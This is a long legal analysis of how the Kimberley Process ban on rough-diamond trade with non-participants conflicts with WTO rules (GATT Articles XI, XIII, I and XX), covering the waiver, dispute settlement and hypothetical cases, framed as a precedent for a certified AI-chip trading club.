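# The WTO waiver for the Kimberley Process diamond ban, and what a certified-chip trading club would need

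## The diamond certification scheme and the WTO rules it met

The Kimberley Process is an international certification scheme for rough diamonds. It began work on 1 January 2003 and aims to keep stones that finance rebel wars out of the ordinary diamond trade. Its member governments, called participants, certify the rough diamonds they export, accept only certified stones from one another, and refuse to trade rough diamonds with any country outside the scheme. That refusal makes the scheme a closed trading club, a group of countries that trade a certain good only with one another and under common conditions. It also conflicts on its face with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have promised not to discriminate among one another and not to ban imports or exports. Since 2003 the conflict has been covered by a waiver, a time-limited WTO decision that suspends a named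 obligation. Countries that agreed to trade advanced AI chips only among themselves, under a common certification, would face the same rules and need their own legal cover.

Conflict diamonds are rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. The Mail & Guardian's *Stemming the trade in blood diamonds* (2002) reported that they helped pay for civil wars in Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sierra Leone. The United Nations Security Council had already imposed diamond sanctions, but the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which implements the certification scheme in the EU, acknowledges that these had neither stopped the flow of conflict diamonds into legitimate trade nor ended the wars. Campaigners wanted to cut off the money. African producers and the diamond industry also worried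 that buyers who could not tell conflict diamonds from legitimate ones might stop buying both. The regulation includes protecting producers' export revenue among its aims.

Talks began in May 2000 in the South African mining town of Kimberley, according to Reuters' *Diamond Scheme Crystallizes but NGO Concerns Remain* (2002). They ended in the Swiss town of Interlaken, where ministers and heads of delegation issued the Interlaken Declaration on 5 November 2002. The declaration backed the scheme and stressed the "widest possible participation", according to IDEX Online's *Interlaken Declaration* (2002). In *NGOs Cautiously Welcome The Launch Of Kimberley Process* (2002), published by the campaign group Global Witness, a coalition of non-governmental organisations welcomed the January start but was disappointed that some countries were not ready for it. The scheme's rules excluded countries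 that were not ready.

### How a parcel of diamonds moves

Under the scheme's text, of which *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008) is an official British copy, Botswana should have internal controls designed to keep conflict diamonds out of its shipments well before it exports a parcel to Belgium. It should also have laws to enforce those controls, penalties that deter violations, and official figures on production and trade. In an annex, the participants also recommend licensing mines, individual diggers, and everyone who buys, sells or carries rough stones.

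When an exporter presents the parcel, Botswana's Exporting Authority may first ask for a declaration that the stones are not conflict diamonds. It then validates a Kimberley Process Certificate, a forgery-resistant document that identifies the shipment as compliant. The stones travel with the certificate in a sealed, tamper-resistant container. Under the annex, the authority also e-mails its counterpart abroad the carat weight, value, origin and certificate serial number, so that the importing side knows what to expect.

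In Belgium, officials apply the EU regulation. They either open every container or use risk analysis to choose which ones to open, and they check the contents against the certificate. They have ten working days to confirm a shipment that meets the conditions. They must detain one that does not, though they may release it if the fault was innocent and has been corrected. Belgium keeps the original certificate for at least three years. Participants also publish trade figures every quarter and production figures twice a year, which will show if a country exports far more than it mines or imports.

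Each certificate covers a parcel of diamonds, which may come from several countries, and the individual stones have no papers of their own. A certificate is therefore about as reliable as the controls of the government that issued it, and a parcel from a country without controls could contain diamonds from any source.

Under Section III(c) of the scheme, which deals with that risk, each participant should ensure that no rough diamonds come in from a non-participant or go out to one. The import ban keeps out stones that no participant has certified. The export ban deprives traders and cutting centres outside the scheme of supply, which gives their governments a reason to join. Both bans apply regardless of where a particular stone was mined or whom its sale funded, so a conflict-free diamond from a peaceful country is barred if that country is a non-participant. The scheme covers only stones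 that are unworked or simply sawn, cleaved or bruted (ground to a rough shape), so polished diamonds and jewellery fall outside it.

### A political undertaking with national laws behind it

The scheme is not a treaty. It has no ratification clause, its participants "recommend" its provisions, and nearly every duty in it is worded with "should". Participants can change the text by consensus at an annual plenary meeting, and they can send a review mission to a country only with its consent. Reporters at Interlaken expected ministers to make what the Mail & Guardian called a "political declaration", which is a fair description of the result.

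Despite the scheme's soft wording, *The Kimberley Process*, a guide from the Antwerp diamond trade body AWDC, describes countries as free to join but bound to implement the scheme once they have. The binding force comes from national and EU law. The EU regulation replaces the scheme's "should" with "shall". Article 3 prohibits the import of rough diamonds unless a participant's authority has validated the certificate, and a non-participant has no authority that could do so. For exports, officials may issue a certificate only after establishing that the diamonds are going to a participant's territory. An annex lists the participants, and the European Commission can amend it. An importer in Antwerp therefore faces an ordinary legal prohibition, with penalties, on buying rough diamonds from a country that is not on the list.

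A WTO complaint is about what a member government does, so a country shut out of the diamond trade would challenge the EU regulation or its equivalent elsewhere. The governments enforcing the ban could not argue in defence that the Kimberley Process obliged them to, because its text is not binding.

In November 2024 the plenary admitted Uzbekistan, bringing the number of participants to 60, and lifted an 11-year embargo on rough diamonds from the Central African Republic, the Kimberley Process (2024) announced. The embargo shows that the scheme can also exclude countries that already participate. In May 2026 the news agency IANS, in *Kimberley Process Meeting in India to focus on sustainable natural diamond trade* (2026), still reported 60 participants, representing 86 countries, with the EU and its 27 member states counted as one participant.

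Only governments make decisions. The World Diamond Council, the industry's body, explains that it and civil society groups attend meetings as observers without a vote, and that every resolution needs the agreement of all participants. This rule makes change slow. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that the council's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, pleaded for a wider definition of conflict diamonds at the plenary that opened in New Delhi on 30 November 2026, after years of failed attempts to change it. The current definition leaves out violence by government forces.

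### The WTO's rules

The WTO has more than 160 members, most of them states, that have accepted a common set of trade agreements. The most important of these for diamonds is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994 (GATT), which covers trade in goods. A government can belong to the WTO without participating in the Kimberley Process, and vice versa. Legal problems arise when a WTO member is not a Kimberley participant, because it holds trade rights against the countries that refuse to trade diamonds with it.

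Two of those rights bear directly on a closed trading club. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, in GATT Article I:1, a member that gives any country's product an advantage must give the same advantage, immediately and unconditionally, to the like product of every WTO member. A country that lets in one member's goods duty-free cannot charge a tariff on the same goods just because they come from another member. Article XI:1 in principle prohibits quantitative restrictions, which are bans, quotas and restrictive licences on imports or exports. Members may still tax trade at the border within agreed limits.

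Both rules have exceptions. The general exceptions in Article XX excuse measures that serve listed aims, such as protecting public morals or human life, provided the government does not apply them in an arbitrary or unjustifiably discriminatory way. The security exceptions in Article XXI cover measures a member takes to protect its essential security interests or to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter. A government can use an exception without prior approval, but it has to defend the measure if another member complains.

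A government seeking a waiver asks the other WTO members beforehand to suspend an obligation for a time. Feichtner (2008), in *The Waiver Power of the WTO*, explains that three-fourths of the members can grant a waiver under Article IX:3 of the agreement that set up the WTO, but that in practice members have decided only by consensus. Consensus means that no member present at the meeting formally objects, so a waiver can pass without the active support of most members, but a single member can hold it up by objecting.

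### How a dispute runs, and where it now stops

Disputes work differently, because otherwise a country accused of breaking the rules could veto its own trial. A case that Brazil brought against the United States in 2026 shows the opening steps. Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* (2026) reports that Brazil filed its complaint on 27 July against additional American duties of 25% and 12.5%, invoking the most-favoured-nation rule among others. The two governments held the required consultations on 25 September but settled nothing. On 24 November Brazil asked for a panel, the WTO's court of first instance, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) notes that a respondent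 can block a panel only at the first request. If Brazil repeats its request at the meeting set for 17 December, the panel will be set up automatically.

A panel hears both sides and writes a report, which binds the parties only once the Dispute Settlement Body, made up of all WTO members, adopts it. Adoption is almost automatic, since it fails only if every member, including the winner, agrees to reject the report. Before adoption, either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats. A government that loses has a reasonable period to bring its measure into line with WTO rules. If it doesn't, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Indonesia made such a request against the EU, which objected that it had amended the disputed regulation in April 2026, according to the EU diplomatic service's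 *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026).

The appeal stage has not functioned since December 2019. Appointments to the Appellate Body need ordinary consensus, which allows the United States to block them alone. At the meeting of 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again. American officials argue that the Appellate Body strayed from the WTO agreements by creating new rights and obligations, and they have listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. They also oppose restarting it while members discuss reform.

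Because the WTO's Appellate Body has no members to hear appeals, a losing party can block a panel report by appealing it. The Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a report while an appeal is open. Lester writes in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that most panel reports have gone "into the void" this way. The winning party then has a favourable report but no binding ruling and no path to authorised retaliation. Some members have agreed to send their appeals to arbitration instead, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, but this helps only when both parties to a dispute belong to it. In October 2026 members also discussed making panel reports final, which would close the gap for everyone, but they have not gone beyond discussion.

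The breakdown of WTO appeals leaves the obligations of countries in a closed trading club unchanged. An excluded WTO member can still take a club country to a panel and obtain a public finding of breach, though it may never be able to enforce that finding. But club countries can no longer count on a final ruling that an exception protects them, because a complainant who loses before the panel can block the ruling as easily as a respondent can, by filing an appeal that no one can hear.

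In 2002 the Appellate Body was still hearing cases, and the negotiators of the diamond scheme had every reason to take WTO law seriously. They wrote in the preamble that the scheme "must be consistent with international law governing international trade". Yet Section III(c) commits participants to stop all trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, whether or not those countries are WTO members. Participation is open "on a global, non-discriminatory basis" to every applicant willing and able to meet the requirements, which makes the exclusion look less like favouritism. But a WTO member that is willing but not yet able to meet them still loses its rough-diamond trade with participants until it can, and the scheme has no rule on whether the ban or the commitment to trade law prevails.

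## Finding the trade rules that a ban on outsiders breaks

A lawyer looking for a breach of WTO rules starts with the text that customs officers apply. For rough diamonds entering or leaving Europe, that text is the EU regulation, and three of its provisions matter here.

Article 3(a) admits only diamonds certified by a participant. In the version in force since February 2003, the Council of the European Union defines a participant as a state, WTO member or other customs territory that meets the scheme's requirements, has notified the scheme's chair and appears in Annex II. Article 3(a) is therefore a paperwork requirement for listed countries but a ban for all others. Officials in Antwerp will detain a parcel from an unlisted country even if its government inspects its diamonds carefully and prints its own certificates.

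The export ban is less obvious because no single article of the Council of the European Union's text forbids exports to outsiders. The ban emerges only from reading Articles 11 and 12 together, as Feichtner does. Article 11(a) prohibits exports to any destination without a certificate from an EU authority, and Article 12(1)(c) reserves that certificate for diamonds bound for a participant. Article 14 requires the authority to detain a shipment that fails the conditions. Trade restrictions quite often sit in licence conditions like these.

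### Article XI:1, the rule against bans

*The Kimberley Process: Conflict Diamonds, WTO Obligations, and the Universality Debate* (Price, 2003) quotes GATT Article XI:1, which protects products that originate in or are destined for another member's territory. The test is therefore whether a WTO member maintains a measure that stops or limits trade with another member by some means other than a charge.

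The import ban meets that test easily. The EU is a WTO member in its own right, the regulation is its own act, and Article 3(a) prohibits the imports rather than imposing a tariff on them. The export ban meets it too, because the authority withholds a licence based on where the goods are going. Unless an exception applies, both bans breach Article XI:1 whenever the other country is a WTO member. The complainant does not have to show that any other country gets better treatment, so the EU would breach this rule even if it banned rough diamonds from every country.

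The negotiators had a close precedent in a dispute over shrimp. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from trawl nets, and a WTO panel found that the ban breached Article XI:1. Price credits this finding to the Appellate Body, but the panel made it, and the United States did not appeal it. Much like the diamond ban, the American ban let in goods from certified countries and kept out goods from others. According to Price, uncertainty about this case was one reason the United States hesitated when the Kimberley talks reached Ottawa in March 2002. A month earlier, the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, had warned of a possible breach of Article XI. Canada and Japan had similar worries.

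Governments now file these measures with the WTO as quantitative restrictions. The EU's entry for the regulation in the WTO's register of such restrictions, *European Union #229 (v.4)* (2024), uses the codes for conditional prohibitions and non-automatic licensing, on both exports and imports. Canada's entry, *Canada #5569 (v.2)* (2024), describes its law as a "conditional prohibition" on exporting and importing rough diamonds. A government does not admit breaking WTO rules by filing an entry. The EU cites the Kimberley waiver as its justification and adds "inter alia" (among other things), which keeps other defences open; Canada lists no justification. But a government that has filed its measure as a quantitative restriction would have trouble persuading a panel that it is something else.

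### Articles XIII:1 and I:1, the rules on equal treatment

GATT permits some quotas and bans, but Article XIII:1 is meant to stop a government from aiming them at a single country. A member may not ban or restrict imports of a product from another member unless it similarly restricts imports of the like product from all third countries. Likewise, it may not ban or restrict exports of a product to another member unless it similarly restricts exports of the like product to all third countries.

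Whether goods are "like" depends on how closely they compete. Panels usually look at physical properties, uses, customs classification and consumers' tastes. Rough diamonds from participants and non-participants fall under the same three customs codes, and a cutter can turn either into the same polished stone. Price reports that American customs officials found it virtually impossible to tell from a physical inspection where a rough diamond came from. The EU's best chance of arguing that the diamonds are not "like" is consumers' tastes, because some buyers would refuse a stone that might have paid for a war. But those buyers object to the war, and many non-participants have no rebels selling diamonds, so likeness seems hard to deny.

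The import ban therefore breaches Article XIII:1, because it admits certified diamonds from participants but no diamonds from non-participants. Feichtner draws this conclusion only for the import ban, but the article also covers goods "destined for" another member. The export ban breaches it too, because a cutter in a participating country can buy rough diamonds from Antwerp while a cutter in an excluded WTO member cannot.

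A ban on outsiders also breaks Article I:1, the most-favoured-nation rule, though the test is different. The complainant must identify an advantage within the article's scope, which covers duties and all rules and formalities connected with importing and exporting. It must then show that the other government gives this advantage to some country's product and withholds it from the complainant's like product. Here the advantage is permission to cross the border with a certificate. The country receiving it need not belong to the WTO. Russia took part in the Kimberley Process from the start but joined the WTO only in 2012, so for nearly ten years an excluded WTO member could have demanded that the EU treat its diamonds as well as Russia's.

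Without an exception, the import ban and the export ban both breach Article I:1, which requires members to extend advantages "unconditionally". The EU might reply that it treats everyone alike, since every parcel needs a certificate. The Appellate Body explained in 2014, in a case about seal products, that a government may attach conditions to an advantage, but not conditions that worsen the competitive position of some members' goods. An exporter in a non-participating country cannot meet the certificate condition on its own, because only its government can join the scheme. The EU also distinguishes by country in its entry in the WTO's import-licensing database, where it states that the system applies to rough diamonds "originating in and coming from a participant".

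A government defending its ban needs permission to depart from all three articles, because a complainant can win by proving a single breach. With permission to depart from Article XI:1 alone, the government could still lose on discrimination. The Kimberley Process had recognised this by early 2002, when a paper for its workshop on WTO conformity named all three articles, and the waiver that followed suspends all three.

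### Two identical parcels

Suppose two parcels of rough diamonds reach Antwerp on the same morning. Each weighs 500 carats and is worth $100,000, and an expert could not tell them apart. The first comes from Country P, a participant in the Kimberley Process, and clears customs within days. The second comes from Country N, a WTO member outside the scheme, and officials detain it because it lacks a valid certificate. Exporters in N sold $10 million worth of rough diamonds to the EU every year before the ban and now sell none there.

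N can complain under Article XI:1 because the EU has banned its product, and under Articles XIII:1 and I:1 because the EU lets in P's identical product. N doesn't have to prove a loss to win, since WTO rules presume that a breach does harm. The size of the loss matters only if N wins, the Dispute Settlement Body adopts the ruling, and the EU keeps the ban past its deadline to comply.

N may then ask for permission to retaliate. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, which governs disputes, the level of retaliation must be "equivalent" to the loss that the breach causes. If the EU contests N's figure, an arbitrator, normally the original panel, compares N's actual trade with the trade it would have had if the EU had complied. Here N has no trade and would have had 10 million dollars a year, so it may block about 10 million dollars a year of imports from the EU. It would probably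 choose European goods worth that much, perhaps wine and machine parts, and raise the tariff on them until the trade mostly stops. The 10 million dollars is the value of the trade affected, not the tariff revenue that N collects. N gets nothing for sales it lost while the case was running.

Much of the argument would be about what compliance means. If the EU could have complied by admitting only stones with independent proof of a clean origin, and exporters in N could supply that proof for 60% of their sales, the loss would fall to 6 million dollars. Such an assumption can affect the result more than any other factor. When Antigua and Barbuda won its case against American restrictions on online gambling, it claimed 3.4 billion dollars a year. The arbitrators assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, and in 2007 they allowed 21 million.

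The loss from the export ban would be harder to calculate. If cutters in N used to buy $3 million worth of rough stones from Antwerp, the lost sales are European, and N's own loss is the work and profit its cutters would have gained from the stones. N would also need a separate case and calculation for each participant that shuts it out.

Real claims would probably be small. In 2004 Canada told the United Nations, on the scheme's behalf, that the scheme covered more than 99.8% of world production, which it valued at 8.5 billion dollars. That leaves less than about 17 million dollars a year for all the producers outside, so the invented Country N would account for more than half of it. Trading centres that mine nothing could also lose business, which production figures don't capture. At Ottawa, the Swiss delegation tried to calm fears of a WTO challenge by saying that all the major producing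 and trading countries were already taking part. But there were potential complainants in 2002. Price lists 37 WTO members that produced or traded rough diamonds without taking part in the talks, among them Nigeria, Guyana and the United Arab Emirates, although several on her list belonged to the EU or would soon join it.

### Trade among participants

The scheme also restricts trade between participants, since a parcel from Botswana needs a certificate to enter Belgium. But when Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone requested the waiver in November 2002, they asked for it to cover only the ban on trade with non-participants. Feichtner reports that the prevailing view in the talks seems to have been that the restrictions among participants were lawful without a waiver.

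Trade among participants differs legally from trade with outsiders. Participants all face the same certificate requirement when they trade with one another, so a participant has no obvious discrimination claim under Article I:1 or XIII:1. Article XI:1 still applies, because a rule that keeps out uncertified stones is a prohibition, and in Feichtner's analysis it too needs an exception. But a participant's exporters can avoid the prohibition by obtaining a certificate from their own government, which has agreed to the requirement.

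Whether agreement ends a legal claim is disputed. The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn argued that it does, in an article that Feichtner discusses. He reasoned that the participants accepted one another's right to apply the scheme when they adopted it through a ministerial declaration, and so contracted out of the GATT rules among themselves. He thought this held even though the scheme's duties were not binding, because a government can have a right to do something without a duty to do it.

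Pauwelyn (2003), in *How to Win a World Trade Organization Dispute*, accepts that a panel may hear only claims under the WTO agreements, but argues that it may apply other international law when it decides whether a defence succeeds. He cites the Lockerbie cases at the International Court of Justice, where the court could hear only Libya's claims under a convention on aviation safety but still took account of a Security Council resolution that Britain and the United States raised in their defence. Pauwelyn also records the opposing view of Joel Trachtman, another trade-law scholar, who argues that the WTO's dispute rules refer so often and so specifically to the WTO agreements that members can hardly have meant panels to apply anything else.

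Feichtner's objection is narrower but more damaging in the case of diamonds. Governments need a binding agreement to contract out of a treaty, and she doubts that the Interlaken Declaration is one. Governments that call themselves "participants" and "launch" a "scheme" do not appear to be giving up treaty rights. The Appellate Body has since made Pauwelyn's position harder to defend. In its 2015 ruling on a dispute between Guatemala and Peru over farm duties, it treated the WTO's own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements as the proper routes for members who want to vary their obligations among themselves.

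Even if Pauwelyn is right, the argument works only against governments that agreed. Country N accepted nothing at Interlaken, and an agreement among other countries cannot take away its rights. This better explains the waiver's narrow scope, because participants, unlike outsiders, had consented and had little reason to sue. But Feichtner notes that a participant that fails the minimum requirements can be treated as a non-participant. Once the EU removes such a country from Annex II, its exporters face the full ban, and its earlier consent is a much weaker answer to its complaint.

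### Could the ban fall outside Article XI?

A defender of the scheme may try to remove one breach by showing that Article XI:1 never applied, for example because the restriction is an internal measure. GATT Article III:4 governs rules on the sale and use of goods inside a country. It requires only that imports get treatment no less favourable than domestic goods, so an even-handed internal rule is lawful without any exception. A ban on selling an unsafe toy, whoever made it, generally remains an internal rule even if customs officers stop the toy at the border. A certificate requirement may also raise questions under the WTO's separate rules on technical standards.

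Feichtner finds the comparison somewhat persuasive, but only for trade among participants. They share the aim of keeping certain people out of the diamond business, and because no international authority polices that business, each government enforces the common rule at its own border. She objects, however, that the participants have not matched the border rule with a restriction on selling uncertified diamonds at home. The EU regulation supports her objection because it contains no internal ban for the border measure to enforce. It treats the Union as one entity without internal borders, so a dealer can send rough stones from Antwerp to the German gem town of Idar-Oberstein without a Kimberley certificate.

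Article 17 of the regulation comes close to a rule on domestic sales. It requires a traders' organisation that wants a place on an official list to have its members undertake not to buy rough diamonds originating in non-participants. Members of listed organisations may then prove lawful import with a signed declaration. But this falls well short of a general rule, because traders need not join such an organisation and the undertaking does not bind those who stay out. Classifying the ban as an internal rule would not help much against an excluded country either. Article III deals with imported goods, so it would not change the legal position of the export ban, and the most-favoured-nation rule expressly extends to the internal rules that Article III:4 covers.

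Price, by contrast, infers that Article XI:1 covers a member acting alone, or even a limited group of members, but arguably not a multilateral initiative that the United Nations has endorsed. The article refers to restrictions maintained by "any member", and she quotes a dictionary that defines "any" as "one indifferently out of any number". She adds that African producers started the Kimberley Process, which makes it unlike the typical case of rich countries imposing their standards on poor ones.

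This history may well help a government defend the ban under an exception, but it is a poor guide to what Article XI:1 covers. In ordinary use, "any member" means every member, whichever one you pick, and the dictionary entry fits that reading better than Price's. A panel would also be reviewing the EU's own regulation, which the scheme did not legally oblige the EU to adopt. Price concedes that the article covers restrictions by a limited group, and the group she describes had more than thirty-five countries, far fewer than the WTO. Only the UN's support could make it more than a limited group, and the General Assembly resolutions that welcomed the scheme created no duty to join it. On her reading, Article XI:1 would not cover a boycott of a fellow WTO member's goods by a large enough group of countries, provided the General Assembly approved.

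## Testing the ban against the public-morals and human-life exceptions

Article XX of GATT could excuse all of these breaches. It lists aims for which a member may depart from the agreement, and two of them might cover the diamond ban. Paragraph (a) excuses measures "necessary to protect public morals", and paragraph (b) those "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". The government that imposed the ban has to prove that the ban qualifies, and a panel tests its defence in two stages.

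At the first stage, the panel asks whether the ban serves the listed aim and is necessary for it. A ban can be necessary without being indispensable. The panel weighs how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it and how much the ban restricts trade. The defence still fails if the complainant proposes a less restrictive measure that the government could reasonably have used to get the same protection.

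A ban that qualifies under either exception must also satisfy the chapeau, the opening words of Article XX. The government may not apply the ban in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail", or that disguises a restriction on trade. By this point the panel has accepted the ban's aim, so it asks why the government treats one country worse than another.

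Few defences pass both stages, but the American campaign group Public Citizen overstated the record when it claimed in an undated brief that attempts to rely on human health or public morals had been "totally shut down". In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a finding that France's ban on asbestos was necessary to protect human life, although it also held that Canada had not proved a breach, so France did not strictly need the exception.

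### Protecting lives abroad

A country that bans asbestos imports keeps out the danger itself, because the fibres cause cancer in people who breathe them. A rough diamond is harmless in itself. Diamond mining often involves serious human rights violations, a point Feichtner credits to Nadakavukaren Schefer's *Stopping Trade in Conflict Diamonds* (2005), but the Kimberley Process does not deal with those. It deals with harm that depends on who sells the stone and what the money buys, as when a rebel commander sells diamonds to a dealer and spends the proceeds on weapons that his soldiers then use. A ban in Antwerp saves lives in Sierra Leone only if it leaves the commander with fewer buyers or a lower price, and if he can't raise the money some other way.

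Price thinks paragraph (b) still covers the ban. She points to the United Nations' long effort to bring peace to the diamond-producing countries and treats its endorsement of the scheme as proof that the scheme is necessary. She also doubts that any panel would second-guess so many governments, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Their support is good evidence that the aim is important and that serious people expected certification to help, but weaker evidence that the ban works. Ziegler and Barnard (2024) argue in *The (Re-)Regulation of International Economic Relations* that the scheme is now falling behind. A panel hearing a case today would want to know how much the ban still contributes.

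Even if the ban were proven to save lives, paragraph (b) might not cover it, because those lives are in other countries. The paragraph does not specify whose life a member may protect. In 1991 a panel limited it to life within the importing country's jurisdiction, in a dispute over tuna nets that killed dolphins, but the GATT members never adopted that report. The Appellate Body left a similar question open in the shrimp case because the turtles also swam in American waters. Marceau (2002), in *WTO Dispute Settlement and Human Rights*, considers it unsettled whether a member may act on abuses entirely within another state. Feichtner calls it "highly doubtful" that paragraph (b) extends to people in other WTO members.

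Paragraph (e) of Article XX gives the defence some help. It excuses measures against the products of prison labour, so the drafters accepted that a country might refuse goods because of how someone treated people abroad. But paragraph (b), the human-life exception, has no similar wording, so a government defending the diamond ban would do better to lead with public morals.

### Refusing to pay for a war

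The public-morals exception protects the conscience of people in the importing country who would otherwise buy the stones. In Antigua and Barbuda's online gambling case, the panel defined public morals as the "standards of right and wrong conduct" that a community or nation maintains, and accepted that these vary with time and place. Feichtner suggests that, under this definition, the EU could argue that its citizens think it wrong to contribute to cruel wars by buying diamonds.

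The causal problem then becomes much smaller, because the EU has to show only that its ban keeps out diamonds whose sellers spend the proceeds on weapons, not that it shortens a war. Certification is a plausible way to do that, since nobody can tell a stone's history by looking at it. The argument's weakness, which Feichtner concedes, is that the scheme is mainly meant to bring peace to Africa, not to protect European morals.

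Bartels, in *WTO Law Aspects of The Clean Trade Project*, examines a similar ban on oil and other resources that a regime sells in violation of its people's rights. He distinguishes between two moral aims a country may have, making other governments respect their obligations and avoiding any part in the wrong itself. He prefers the second because international law holds a state responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit an unlawful act. That rule fits conflict diamonds poorly, since the sellers are rebels and not states. But the wish to have no part in a killing can be a moral standard even if no treaty requires it, and a case about seals suggests that a panel would accept it as one.

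In 2009 the EU banned most seal products because its citizens objected to how hunters killed the animals, many of them in Canada. As with diamonds, the product was harmless and the wrong took place abroad. Conconi and Voon (2015) report that the Appellate Body found the ban provisionally necessary to protect public morals but rejected it under the chapeau. The Appellate Body let the EU choose its own level of moral protection and did not require proof that seal hunting endangered European morals. It noted that the concern involved hunts outside the EU, but left open whether the exception has territorial limits because neither side had argued the point. If the exception can cover seal fur because of how the seal died, it is hard to see why it could not cover diamonds whose sale funds the killing of people.

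Such a broad reading worries some trade lawyers because a government can call almost anything immoral. Serpin replies in *The Public Morals Exception* that the ruling on seals left the procedural safeguards in place and that wide discretion is good for the trading system. Even people who would gain from a broad reading don't take it for granted. ILAW Network's *Recognising the ILO Fundamental Labour Rights at the WTO* (2022) proposes that members adopt an official interpretation confirming that public morals include basic labour rights and addressing the limits the chapeau might impose.

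A 2020 panel report shows a limit to the public-morals exception. The United States had imposed extra tariffs on Chinese goods and defended them as a response to theft of technology and other unfair practices. The panel accepted that norms against stealing and unfair competition could be public morals, but rejected the defence because the United States had not explained how taxing the particular products it chose would protect those morals. The United States appealed, so the report never became binding, but its reasoning is useful for assessing the Kimberley ban. Rebels sell rough diamonds, so the ban has a much closer link between product and wrong, though only for stones that might have come from rebels.

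A complainant would also point out that the ban leaves out polished stones and sales within the EU. Bartels warns that a moral claim has to be consistent, so a country could not ban imported pornography while allowing the same material from domestic producers. Feichtner thinks a panel could overlook these gaps by reading Article XX in light of the Kimberley text, which many WTO members agreed on. That argument works best against a complainant that took part in the agreement.

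Woody (2007), in *Diamonds on the Souls of Her Shoes*, argues that paragraph (a) would defeat any WTO challenge, so the waiver is not needed. Woody also predicts that the scheme will have little or no impact on the trade in conflict diamonds because it is voluntary. This prediction weakens the argument, because a measure that contributes almost nothing to its aim is not necessary for it. The defence is stronger if the aim is only to keep conflict diamonds out of a country's own market, provided the certificates are reliable enough to do that.

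Most writers share Woody's view of the law. Feichtner lists Price, Pauwelyn and Nadakavukaren Schefer among those who think the general or security exceptions justify the trade restrictions, and describes the trade lawyer K. R. Gray as more critical. WTO members acknowledged the importance of the ban's aim when they agreed to the waiver, citing "the extraordinary humanitarian nature of this issue", according to an Associated Press report in the trade magazine JCK. A government would therefore have a fair chance of passing the first stage under paragraph (a), at least for diamonds from countries in conflict or without controls. Feichtner's doubts are mostly about peaceful countries that have stayed outside the Kimberley Process.

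### The outsider with clean diamonds

Suppose Country N, the invented WTO member whose parcel was detained in Antwerp, has never had a rebel movement. It licenses its mines, seals every parcel and prints certificates as hard to forge as Kimberley ones. But it has not joined the Kimberley Process, so the EU keeps its diamonds out. The regulation gives N no other way to show that its stones are conflict-free.

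N would first argue that the ban is unnecessary because the EU could protect its citizens' consciences just as well by admitting stones with reliable proof of origin. In the seal case, Canada and Norway similarly proposed that the EU admit products from hunts certified as humane. The Appellate Body found that this was not a reasonable alternative because hunts are so hard to monitor. But the EU had refused such certificates from every commercial hunt, whereas it accepts government certificates for diamonds from dozens of participants, so it can't claim that this kind of proof is useless.

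The EU would have to explain what participation adds to a certificate. It could reasonably answer that officials in Antwerp can check a participant's certificate against its published figures, its advance notice of the parcel and the findings of any review mission, but have nothing to check N's certificate against. This is a good reason to exclude N as long as it keeps its figures secret. If N offers the same figures, notices and inspections without joining, the EU no longer has a safety reason to exclude it.

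The same dispute would arise under the chapeau, over which conditions to compare. Price argues that conditions differ between participants and non-participants because conflict diamonds can more easily enter a country that does not require certificates. That is true of many non-participants but not of N, and Price admits that a non-participant might adopt equivalent standards. Feichtner compares countries by whether they have an internal conflict, which puts N in the same position as any peaceful participant. Bartels compares the conditions relevant to the policy behind the measure, which for diamonds would presumably be the likelihood that a parcel contains conflict stones. That likelihood depends on the presence of rebels and the quality of controls, and N does well on both.

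So the EU would need a reason for treating N worse than a participant, and its real reason is to press N to join. Feichtner considers this the main purpose of the complete ban, and she objects that Article XX does not list broad membership of an international scheme among its aims. In 2007 the Appellate Body ruled on Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, which Brazil defended as a health measure because mosquitoes breed in waste tyres. Brazil had exempted its partners in a regional trade bloc after losing a case before the bloc's tribunal. The Appellate Body held that the exemption made the ban unjustifiably discriminatory because the reason for the exemption was unrelated to health.

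The EU could answer that membership does serve the aim. Each country that joins leaves rebels with one fewer place to sell, so pressure on outsiders protects public morals and perhaps lives. This is a serious argument, and WTO law allows considerable pressure. In the shrimp case, the Appellate Body said that making market access depend on another country's policies may be a common feature of the measures that Article XX excuses. The EU may therefore press N to adopt proper controls, but N already has them, so further pressure can only secure N's membership.

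Bartels thinks it is easy to defend blocking banned goods that arrive through a third country, since they would otherwise get around the ban. He considers taxing that country's other products until it adopts its own ban too remote from the moral aim. By the same reasoning, the EU can defend banning diamond imports from a country outside the Kimberley Process if smugglers might route diamonds through it, but will struggle to do so if that country's controls already prevent this.

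The export ban is even harder to defend. A dealer in Antwerp who sells a conflict-free stone to a cutter in N sends no money to rebels. The EU could argue that unsupervised cutters may mix certified stones with conflict stones and polish both, and that the scheme doesn't cover polished stones. That would justify refusing to supply a badly supervised cutting centre, but not N, whose government tracks the stones. Banning exports to N does little except punish it for staying out of the scheme.

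### Does open membership answer the objection?

Price and Pauwelyn defend the ban on the ground that N could join the Kimberley Process. They take this defence from the shrimp case, which the United States lost under the chapeau partly because it had acted alone. It had negotiated a turtle convention with five Latin American countries but had not seriously tried to reach an agreement with the Asian countries that brought the case. Musto and Redgwell add that the United States had no common standard to apply, because the main treaty on trade in endangered species listed sea turtles but required no specific measures to protect them. The Kimberley Process compares much better, since it was negotiated over two years and its membership is open. Price concludes that agreements of this kind are presumptively not discriminatory.

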